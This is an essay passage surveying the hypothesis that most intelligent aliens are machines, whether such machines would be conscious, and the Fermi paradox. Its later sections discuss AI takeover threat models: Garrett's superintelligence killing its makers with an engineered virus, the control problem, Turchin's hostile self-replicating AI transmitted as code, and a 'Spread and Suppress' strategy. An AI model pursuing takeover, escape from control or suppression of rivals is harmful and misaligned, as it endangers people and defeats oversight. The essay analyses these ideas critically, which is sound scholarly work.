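The machines' age is a more serious problem. In the Nautilus essay, Schneider claims the resemblance only for some of the first superintelligent AIs, and says that a machine that keeps improving itself could soon become unrecognisable. But the case for a machine majority depends on the machines being millions or billions of years old, and machines that old are the least likely to resemble anybody's brain. AI on Earth has also not developed as she expected. The leading systems of 2026 are only loosely modelled on the brain and acquired most of their abilities by training on human writing.

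### Would they feel anything?

Schneider uses "consciousness" to mean felt experience, such as seeing a sunrise or smelling fresh bread. She has changed her mind about whether advanced alien machines would have it. Her paper *Alien Minds* was discussed in press coverage quoted in Daily Kos' *Midday open thread* in December 2014. Two months later she told UConn Today that the universe might contain intelligence without consciousness, but that this was unlikely. She saw no scientific evidence for biological naturalism, the view that experience depends on something special about our biology. Conscious Entities attributes the same conclusion to the paper, and the abstract of another version, in her anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, also reaches it. A catalogue dates that version to 2009, but the text discusses Bostrom's 2014 book, so it must come from a later edition.

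By December 2016 she was leaning the other way. In the Nautilus essay she argues that only a small part of what the human brain does is conscious, and that consciousness goes with new tasks that need attention, whereas an experienced driver on a familiar road can manage without it. A superintelligence would be an expert in everything, so nothing would be new to it, and a machine improving its own efficiency might eliminate consciousness. She also expects engineers to avoid making conscious machines, because a company whose robots clean up nuclear reactors or fight wars would not want to be accused of slavery. She had become less sure about silicon too. Carbon seems better suited to complex life, and she thought the chemical difference might also affect consciousness.

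The comparison with the driver is weaker than it looks, because drivers who stop paying attention to the road are still conscious and thinking about something else. Schneider also assumes that a designer could remove consciousness from a mind without reducing its intelligence. If experience is simply what certain useful kinds of information processing are like from the inside, removing it would also remove that processing and make the machine less capable.

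Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, replied in the same month with *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?* (2016). He agrees that machines would probably outcompete biological life, but he doubts they would run out of new problems. Mathematics alone can supply problems of any difficulty. A machine might not care about those, but it would have to care about other machines, because being slightly more intelligent than a superintelligent rival is an advantage. Schwitzgebel sees no level of intelligence at which this would stop being true.

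Schwitzgebel also argues that a large mind has to share information widely among its parts to act coherently for long. Suppose a machine detects a lot of light from one direction, reports this to other machines, and adjusts its long-term plans accordingly. Many scientific theories associate consciousness with this kind of sharing, and on those theories the machine would be conscious of the light. One commenter, who builds AI systems, objected that the routines for sharing information are much like any others and seem unlikely to produce experience. Schwitzgebel answered that he meant them only as a sign of consciousness in a system that was already a plausible candidate for it.

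Another commenter, whom Schwitzgebel addresses as Eliezer, disputed the point about competition, arguing that the first superintelligence to get a few hours ahead of its rivals would have every reason to suppress them and could then spread without copying errors or evolving. On this view, there might be only one superintelligence in any region within its reach. Schwitzgebel found this plausible for Earth but not for so large a part of the universe, because distant parts of such a mind could not coordinate and might split into competitors. The distances support his reply, since a signal takes tens of thousands of years to cross even one galaxy like ours. Even if one machine did suppress all the others, it would still have to share information among its own parts.

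### The chip test

Schneider proposed an experiment to find out whether silicon can support consciousness. Researchers are already developing brain chips to treat memory problems. If surgeons one day put such chips into the parts of the brain responsible for conscious functions, patients could report whether they had lost any of their experience. In the full version of the test, surgeons replace the brain piece by piece, and the patient checks for a loss after each step. If the whole brain becomes silicon and the patient never notices a loss, silicon passes the test. A failure would be less conclusive, because one chip might be badly made, but repeated failures would be evidence against silicon itself.

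Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the chip test will not convince the people it is meant for. Anyone who needs the test must already suspect that a person with an all-silicon brain could wrongly claim to be conscious, and so has no good reason to trust a patient whose brain is nine-tenths silicon, or half silicon. They imagine replacing a region that normally produces the feeling of thirst. When the part of the brain responsible for introspection queries that region, a well-made chip returns the same signal as the old neurons did, so the patient reports feeling thirsty whether or not any feeling remains. Replacing the brain gradually doesn't help, because a gradual change can be easier to miss than a sudden one.

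This objection seems right for anyone who doubts that silicon can support consciousness at all. The test might still persuade someone with a narrower doubt, such as that chips would affect experience in a way patients would notice. A pass would show that silicon can support consciousness as part of a human mind. That would remove one reason for doubting that alien machines are conscious, but it would not show whether those machines had redesigned themselves to do without consciousness, as the efficiency argument predicts.

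### Alien machines and mimics

Schwitzgebel has since developed a more general argument with the philosopher Jeremy Pober in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2026). They begin with the Copernican principle, the assumption that we do not occupy a special position in the universe. They call a creature behaviourally sophisticated if it can pursue complex goals, communicate in complex ways and cooperate, and they assume that such creatures arise at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. If only humans and a few others were conscious, we would be inexplicably lucky. They conclude that we should assume any behaviourally sophisticated alien is conscious unless we have a specific reason for doubt.

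Mimicry is one such reason. The viceroy butterfly looks like the poisonous monarch because the resemblance puts off predators, so its colours are poor evidence that it is poisonous. Likewise, a toy says "hello" because children recognise the word, so the sound is no evidence that the toy means to greet anyone. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that large language models are mimics too, because their basic training rewards them for matching human text. We therefore cannot infer consciousness from the models' humanlike answers, though this does not show that they lack it.

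Schwitzgebel and Pober think the Copernican default usually applies to machines built by aliens. A probe sent across the Galaxy would need to explore, take measurements, repair itself and cope with emergencies, and its designers would have little reason to make it imitate anybody. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that an alien could be a mimic, but they expect this to be uncommon.

By their distinction, a friendly greeting from an alien probe that had learned English from our broadcasts would be poor evidence of friendliness or of any feeling at all. The probe would be copying human signals for a human audience, which they define as mimicry. The way it had looked after itself on the journey would be better evidence. Aliens might have trained their first AIs on their own writing, as we do, but if the machines had then survived for a million years without their makers, imitation would no longer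 explain most of what they did.

The Copernican argument is also weaker against Schneider's view than it seems. It works well against the idea that only creatures with our biology are conscious, because that would make us special for no apparent reason. Schneider's hypothesis is that evolved creatures are generally conscious, but that machines lose consciousness when they redesign themselves for efficiency. This would not make humans special among evolved species, and it gives a reason why machines would differ from those species. The Copernican argument therefore cannot refute the efficiency argument, which has to be judged on its own merits.

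Schwitzgebel and Pober disagree about silicon. In a companion manuscript, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, they argue that consciousness can probably arise in several kinds of chemistry, since it is unlikely that all life elsewhere uses exactly our molecules. They also accept that no chip could do everything a neuron does, because neurons respond to blood flow, diffusing gases and thousands of ion channels. They conclude only that a silicon mind would probably not have humanlike experience, though it might have some other kind. Pober would assume that today's computer chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept other materials, excluding silicon is arbitrary if it can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.

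### Why are we not machines?

If the universe is full of vast conscious machines, it is a little surprising that we are not among them. Pereira (2017) bases an argument on this idea in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*. The argument is mainly about AI on Earth, but Pereira also applies it to alien superintelligence, without citing Dick or Schneider.

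Anthropic arguments draw conclusions from the fact that we exist as the kind of observer we are. Bostrom proposed reasoning as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some suitable group. Pereira takes the group to be all conscious beings, which raises a difficulty because animals greatly outnumber humans. Pereira therefore weights each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it, so a human counts for more than a mouse. But a superintelligence would then count for far more than a human. If such minds were common and conscious, they would have nearly all the experience in the universe, and a random sample would almost certainly land on one of them. Since we are human, Pereira concludes that they are probably rare.

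An illustration with invented numbers shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that conscious machines, if there are any, have k times as much weighted experience as all biological creatures together. Finding that you are biological then changes the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{conscious machines})}{P(\text{no conscious machines})} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{1}{1+k} \times \frac{P(\text{conscious machines})}{P(\text{no conscious machines})}$$

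If k is a million, even odds become about a million to one against conscious machines. If the machines are not conscious, they are not in the sample, and our being biological is no evidence against their existence, however many there are. Anyone who accepts both Dick's conclusion and Pereira's rule therefore has a strong reason to think that the machines feel nothing. Pereira considers this possibility but is not convinced, because brains are conscious even though individual neurons understand no more than the parts of a computer do.

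The rule is easy to doubt. Nobody can measure the size of a mind in the required sense, and Pereira introduces the weighting because humans would not otherwise be typical. Some philosophers also think that your existence favours theories with more observers. With the same weighting, that would multiply the odds by 1 + k and cancel the effect exactly. The argument is still a useful check on the Copernican one, because both assume that we are typical but lead to opposite conclusions. Schwitzgebel and Pober infer that other intelligent beings are conscious like us, while Pereira infers that we would not be typical if most conscious experience belonged to enormous machines.

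### Schneider's position since 2025

Schneider still holds that the most intelligent aliens are probably superintelligent AI. In *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, an essay of November 2025, she argues that chatbots such as ChatGPT are not conscious, and that their claims to have feelings come from training on a huge amount of human writing about feelings. She says that AI built from living nerve cells has at least a basic level of consciousness, although later in the essay she places it in a "Grey Zone" of uncertain cases. This zone also includes neuromorphic computers, which imitate the brain's workings more closely than ordinary chips do.

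Schneider now thinks that whether a non-biological machine is conscious depends on the physics of the particular device, especially quantum effects in its material. In 2015, by contrast, she saw no scientific evidence that the material mattered. Her current view also differs from the efficiency argument, which was about what a superintelligence would need. The title of a recent interview, The Trajectory's *Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not*, suggests that she remains doubtful about consciousness in general.

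Schneider recommends using several tests together, because no single one is reliable enough. One, which she devised with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner, checks whether a machine can talk sensibly about ideas such as life after death without having learned about consciousness from anyone else. Researchers would have to keep the machine away from the internet and from most information about minds, which would be hard even in a laboratory. They could not do this with an alien machine, which might already have learned about consciousness from the species that built it.

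## Machine aliens in public statements and in arguments about AI risk

Seth Shostak, senior astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, has probably done more than anyone else to tell the public that aliens may be machines. He raised the idea in his 1998 book *Sharing the Universe*, so he did not get it from Dick's 2003 paper. *Post-biological Implications for SETI* (Tough, 2002) quotes the passage, in which Shostak asks "But what if E.T. isn't biological?" and suggests that astronomers consider aiming their radio telescopes at "some unconventional targets", such as dense clouds of gas between the stars. *The Shape of Intelligence*, an extract from the same book, describes a more familiar alien that is probably warm-blooded, lives on land, weighs between ten pounds and ten tons, and has its brain in its head.

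Dick cited the page about machines in Shostak's book in 2003, and his congress paper *The Postbiological Universe* (2006) lists the book again. Dick's influence on Shostak is harder to establish. In *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009), presented in the same series of congress sessions three years after Dick's paper, Shostak spoke of "post-biological intelligence". But the abstract does not name Dick, and neither does Shostak's introduction to a set of essays on the subject from a 2015 symposium. Shostak already had the idea, though he may have picked up the word "post-biological" from Dick.

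### Shostak's timeline

Shostak argues that we can hear only aliens who have radio or something like it. Humans invented radio around 1900 and the computer in 1945, he notes in *Electronic E.T*, and he expects them to build thinking machines this century. If other species develop at a similar pace, each is both audible and biological for only a short time. Marketplace (2010) quotes him as saying that this change comes "within a few hundred years of inventing radio", and in the SETI Institute's 2015 collection *The True Nature of Aliens* he shortens the interval to a century or two. Searches aimed at habitable planets may therefore be "chasing a very short-lived prey", according to the 2009 abstract.

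In an undated interview with Pigdog Journal, he explained why he expected the machines to take over. He said engineers would use one machine to design a better one, repeat the process, feed the result the world's libraries, and let it run all or part of the world, because "if you don't do it, maybe the next guy does it". Dick's Intelligence Principle rests partly on the same reasoning.

Shostak told Popular Science (2010) that astronomers could spend "at least a few percent of our time" on places that might suit machines better than living things. *Electronic E.T* also suggests looking along lines that join two energy-rich places, presumably to catch a beam sent between them. A few percent seems about right, because the timeline shows that biological transmitters are short-lived but gives no reason to think that machines transmit anything we could pick up. Dick concluded from a similar timeline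 that direct radio contact was unlikely.

In *ET machines sought by astronomer* (2010), Shostak blames the expectation of biological aliens on human bias and recalls that scientists once believed a society of engineers had irrigated Mars. The example can also be used against him, because expecting to find machine aliens in an age of computers resembles seeing canals on Mars in an age of great canals.

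In a *Guardian* article of June 2021, Seth Shostak used a different argument. In a passage quoted in Stranger Dimensions' *Seth Shostak* (2021), he wrote that our fastest rockets would take 75,000 years to reach even the nearest star. No living thing could survive the trip, he argued, so any visitors would be machines. He did not think there had been any visitors. Futurism quotes him as finding it "overwhelmingly likely" that the Galaxy contains aliens, but not that they are in our airspace. The argument from distance is stronger than the one from the timeline, but it shows only that visitors would be machines. Nearly all aliens could still be biological, just as humans are biological but have so far sent only robots to Mars.

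### Davies, Rees and the press

Paul Davies, another forerunner Dick credits, argued in *The Eerie Silence* (2010) that biological intelligence is only a passing phase. Martin Rees, a cosmologist and then Britain's Astronomer Royal, said at the Cheltenham Science Festival that any signal would come from machines (Knapton 2015, *Astronomer Royal*).

Rees has made the case in several articles since. In Nautilus he writes that inorganic intelligence will overtake humans in perhaps one or two centuries and then evolve for billions of years. He thinks we would be very unlikely to catch aliens in the "brief sliver of time" before the same happened to them. In a passage from his article in The Conversation, which Mind Matters' *Astronomer* (2021) reprints, he adds a cyborg stage between humans and inorganic intelligence. This is almost exactly Dick's sequence, but Rees does not credit him in either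 passage. In 2023 Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio restated the view in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*.

Journalists have tended to present these people as a school of thought. IFLScience groups Shostak and Rees with the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb as big names to whom the answer "is clear". Journalists also tend to leave out the qualifications attached to the claims. Universe Today, summarising Dick, wrote that "The majority of worlds out there are already postbiological", which is much more than he claims.

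The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it looks. Rees and Davies chaired the 2015 symposium that Shostak introduced, and all of these writers extrapolate from humans alone. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) does too when it says that what happened on Earth may have happened elsewhere. The writers also make different claims. Dick's is about most intelligent life, Shostak's in 2021 was about visitors, and Rees's is mainly about what we would detect.

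Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines* suggests that machine aliens might help explain why we have seen no aliens, and the *Scientific American* article makes a similar suggestion. But the kind of machines Shostak describes in *Living Machines* would make their absence harder to explain. He calculates that machines moving at one percent of the speed of light could spread through the Galaxy in a few tens of millions of years, and adds that this would have widespread consequences even if it had happened only rarely.

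### Is it safe to send signals?

Dick quotes MacGowan and Ordway's warning about highly intelligent automata, but he says little about how their makers might keep control of them. He writes that immortal machines would have a capacity for "great good or evil", and takes his examples from science fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots try to help humanity, while Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers seek out and destroy life. Dick also mentions David Brin's point that such killers would explain the silence from other civilizations. In his 2008 *New Scientist* article, Dick invited AI researchers to place their work in a cosmic context because he saw an intellectual opportunity, not a danger.

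Schneider argues that an alien superintelligence could be more dangerous to us than biological aliens, and that Active SETI, which means sending deliberate signals to other stars, is therefore reckless. Nobody on Earth would have had any say in the machine's goals, and it might have escaped the control of the species that built it. Bostrom had made the difficulty of controlling an AI much more intelligent than its makers, known as the control problem, prominent in 2014.

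Defenders of Active SETI reply that it is too late to hide, because our signals already leak into space. They are partly right. The radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, cites simulations in which an advanced civilisation could detect the combined emissions of our mobile networks and radars. But our earliest broadcasts have travelled only a little over a hundred light years, and a powerful beam aimed at a star is much easier to detect than leakage. A deliberate signal could therefore still alert a civilisation that has not noticed us.

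A second reply is that advanced minds may not care about us. Schneider has said she suspects their goals are too different from ours for them to want contact. Indifferent minds could still be dangerous, since a machine that wanted the Sun's energy could take it without ill will towards us. But such a machine would want the Sun whether or not we had sent it a signal. Sending signals adds to the danger mainly if the machine ignores empty planetary systems and reacts to possible rivals.

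*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that might behave like this. Dick is a co-author, and the report uses his Intelligence Principle. About 25 people met at MIT in June 2025 to discuss computers powered by the hot gas around giant black holes. One possible strategy for such a mind, "Spread and Suppress", is to take over the best energy source in a galaxy before anyone else can, and then suppress its rivals. It might broadcast its presence loudly to frighten off competitors. Another kind of mind might hide by sending its waste heat out along the black hole's jets, though this would make it less efficient. The participants were looking for things that telescopes could detect and did not estimate how likely either strategy was, so the report supports Schneider's worry only as a possibility.

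Allen Tough drew the opposite lesson from Dick's hypothesis. He argued that if the Galaxy is full of very intelligent machines, one of their probes has presumably reached the Solar System already, and we should invite it to talk. Eighty scientists, students and artists had posted such an invitation on the web. The invitation adds little to the risk, because only a probe already reading our websites would see it.

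The Russian futurist Alexei Turchin has argued that even listening could be dangerous. A message might contain the design of a computer and a program to run on it, and the program might be a hostile AI that used the computer to send out more copies of itself. Such an AI would travel at the speed of light without ships. Turchin's scenario does not depend on Dick's idea that most intelligent aliens are machines, since one sender would be enough, but the recipients would have to build a machine they did not understand. A rule against running alien code would help only if everyone who could receive the message obeyed it.

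### The route into futurist circles

Dick's hypothesis reached futurists before the journal published it. Tough responded to a version in the proceedings of a SETI meeting in April 2002, and he recommended Dick to his readers along with Moravec, Kurzweil and Bradbury. In August 2003 Anders Sandberg posted the abstract of the journal paper to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in transforming humanity through technology, and said it had caught his eye. Ćirković wrote about SETI for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which transhumanists had founded, and he and Bradbury thanked Bostrom, Hanson and Sandberg in the 2005 preprint of their paper.

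These links show that some of the people who shaped the debate about AI risk had come across Dick's idea or at least worked with people who used it, but not that their arguments came from him. Hanson published his essay on the Great Filter in 1998. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggests that powerful minds elsewhere may already have established norms, and that we may have reason to build a superintelligence that would respect them. Like Dick, he thinks much older minds may exist, but his argument is about how we should behave if they do, and it doesn't require most of them to be artificial.

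### AI as the Great Filter

Hanson's argument begins with the series of steps between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Since we see no such civilisation, at least one step, the filter, must be extremely hard. If the filter lies behind us, for instance at the origin of life, we have been lucky. If it lies ahead, something stops nearly every civilisation at about our level or a little later. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes Bostrom's two conditions for a technology to be the filter: virtually all advanced civilisations must discover it, and the discovery must almost always lead to disaster.

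Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI meets both. He describes two ways it might destroy a civilisation. Rival groups may give AI control of their weapons, and its speed could then turn a conflict into a nuclear war. Or a superintelligence may see its makers as a nuisance and kill them, perhaps with an engineered virus. Colonies on other planets would offer some protection, but Garrett thinks AI develops so much faster than space travel that the disaster would happen before they were established.

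He puts the lifetime L of a communicating civilisation at 100 to 200 years. For the rest of the Drake equation he takes 0.1 as the product of the three astronomical factors and an optimistic 0.1 for the next three, which gives

$$N \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L$$

The failure of searches so far does not favour an L of 200 years over one of 10,000. With an L of 200 years, there would be only one or two such civilisations in the Galaxy at any time, which fits that failure. An L of 10,000 years would give a hundred of them. That fits too, because they would typically be thousands of light years apart, and radio searches have covered only a modest percentage of the few hundred thousand relevant stars nearby, according to *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026).

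Of Garrett's two disasters, the nuclear war destroys the machines along with their makers, but the superintelligence survives the virus. It needs no food or air, and Garrett says that a postbiological civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He takes the absence of such civilisations as further evidence for a filter. But such a filter would have to eliminate the machines too, and an AI takeover doesn't explain why they would die.

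An engineered virus with no AI behind it would be a better candidate. In the biotechnology paper's model, if each of a million people has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilisation, half of all civilisations are destroyed within about 700 years and leave no successors.

### Why would the machines stay at home?

Dick noticed the difficulty in 2003, when he wrote that roaming probes might lead to "an AI version of the Fermi Paradox". He hoped the unfamiliar psychology of machines would suggest new solutions. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, develops the objection in reply to Garrett, without citing Dick. He accepts that AI may destroy civilisations early, but he thinks it would be strange if a civilisation that had industry in space running without living workers never sent anything to another star.

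The cost would be very small. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at one percent of the speed of light carries 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours. Sending one to each of the 10,000 planetary systems Ivliev counts within a hundred light years, over 10,000 years, means launching one a year. He writes the condition for doing this as

$$pV > c$$

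where V is the value the civilisation places on its own survival and knowledge, p is the chance per billion years of a local catastrophe that would end it, and c is the cost of sending backups elsewhere. Since c is tiny, almost any concern for the long term is enough.

The inequality leaves out the risk that the backups create. A copy many light years away is an AI that nobody can supervise, so a superintelligence would face its own control problem. Ivliev answers that the probes would replicate only within limits and could be shut down. That might not satisfy a cautious machine. But caution, like migration, explains the silence only if there are no exceptions, perhaps even within a single civilisation. Curtis and colleagues point out that a mind spread around a black hole might be a loose collection of smaller minds, and that one of them could announce its location against the wishes of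 the rest.

Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation with automated space industry arose within reach of us. But he also expects such civilisations to expand quietly, with small probes that are often dormant. Astronomers have hardly looked for such probes, so the failure to find any is weak evidence that none exist. The objection to Garrett is much stronger if at least some of the machines build things visible from a distance.

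Garrett has since proposed that civilisations may last a very long time but soon become undetectable. This time he cites Dick's papers on the postbiological universe, as well as Ćirković and Bradbury. (The 2024 paper cites De Visscher for the prediction that aliens would be machines, but not Dick.) If technology improves exponentially at a rate α, the period during which we can detect it is

$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

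K_min is the level at which a technology becomes detectable from other stars, and K_max is the level beyond which we no longer know how to look for it. Garrett assumes that K_max is a million times K_min. A civilisation whose technology doubles every 25 years is then detectable for about 500 years, and one whose technology doubles every year for about 20. With his optimistic values for the Drake equation, a 20-year detectable period gives an average of 0.2 detectable civilisations in the Galaxy. Garrett calls this a "transcendence filter".

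It avoids the main objection to Garrett's earlier paper, because the machines no longer have to die. But the formula applies to technologies that go out of date, such as radio broadcasting, and energy use does not. Garrett accepts that large structures and their waste heat could remain visible for millions of years, and he recommends looking for them. His model explains the lack of detected signals much better than the lack of visible structures or waste heat.

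Hanson and three colleagues offered another explanation in 2021. In their model of "grabby aliens", some civilisations expand fast, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. We could only have evolved somewhere they had not yet reached. If they expand at close to the speed of light, we would also have little time to see them coming. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that started a billion light years away and spread at nine-tenths of light speed would arrive only about 110 million years after its first light. The model applies equally to living things and machines, and does not rely on the Intelligence Principle. It is consistent with AI replacing its makers and expanding wherever it is built, as long as it is built rarely enough.

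Dick's thesis is therefore incompatible with Garrett's first explanation and compatible with the others. Dick says that if civilisations last less than a few hundred years, "we do not live in a postbiological universe". A takeover by AI, however, is one way a postbiological universe would come about. In that case, Dick needs a separate reason for the silence, such as distance, rarity, or machines we cannot detect.

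None of this is reassuring about AI on Earth. If machines that replace their makers usually become visible, the fact that we have seen none is evidence that such takeovers have been rare nearby. But they could be rare because few civilisations ever build AI, in which case their rarity would not show that a civilisation that has built AI is safe from a takeover.
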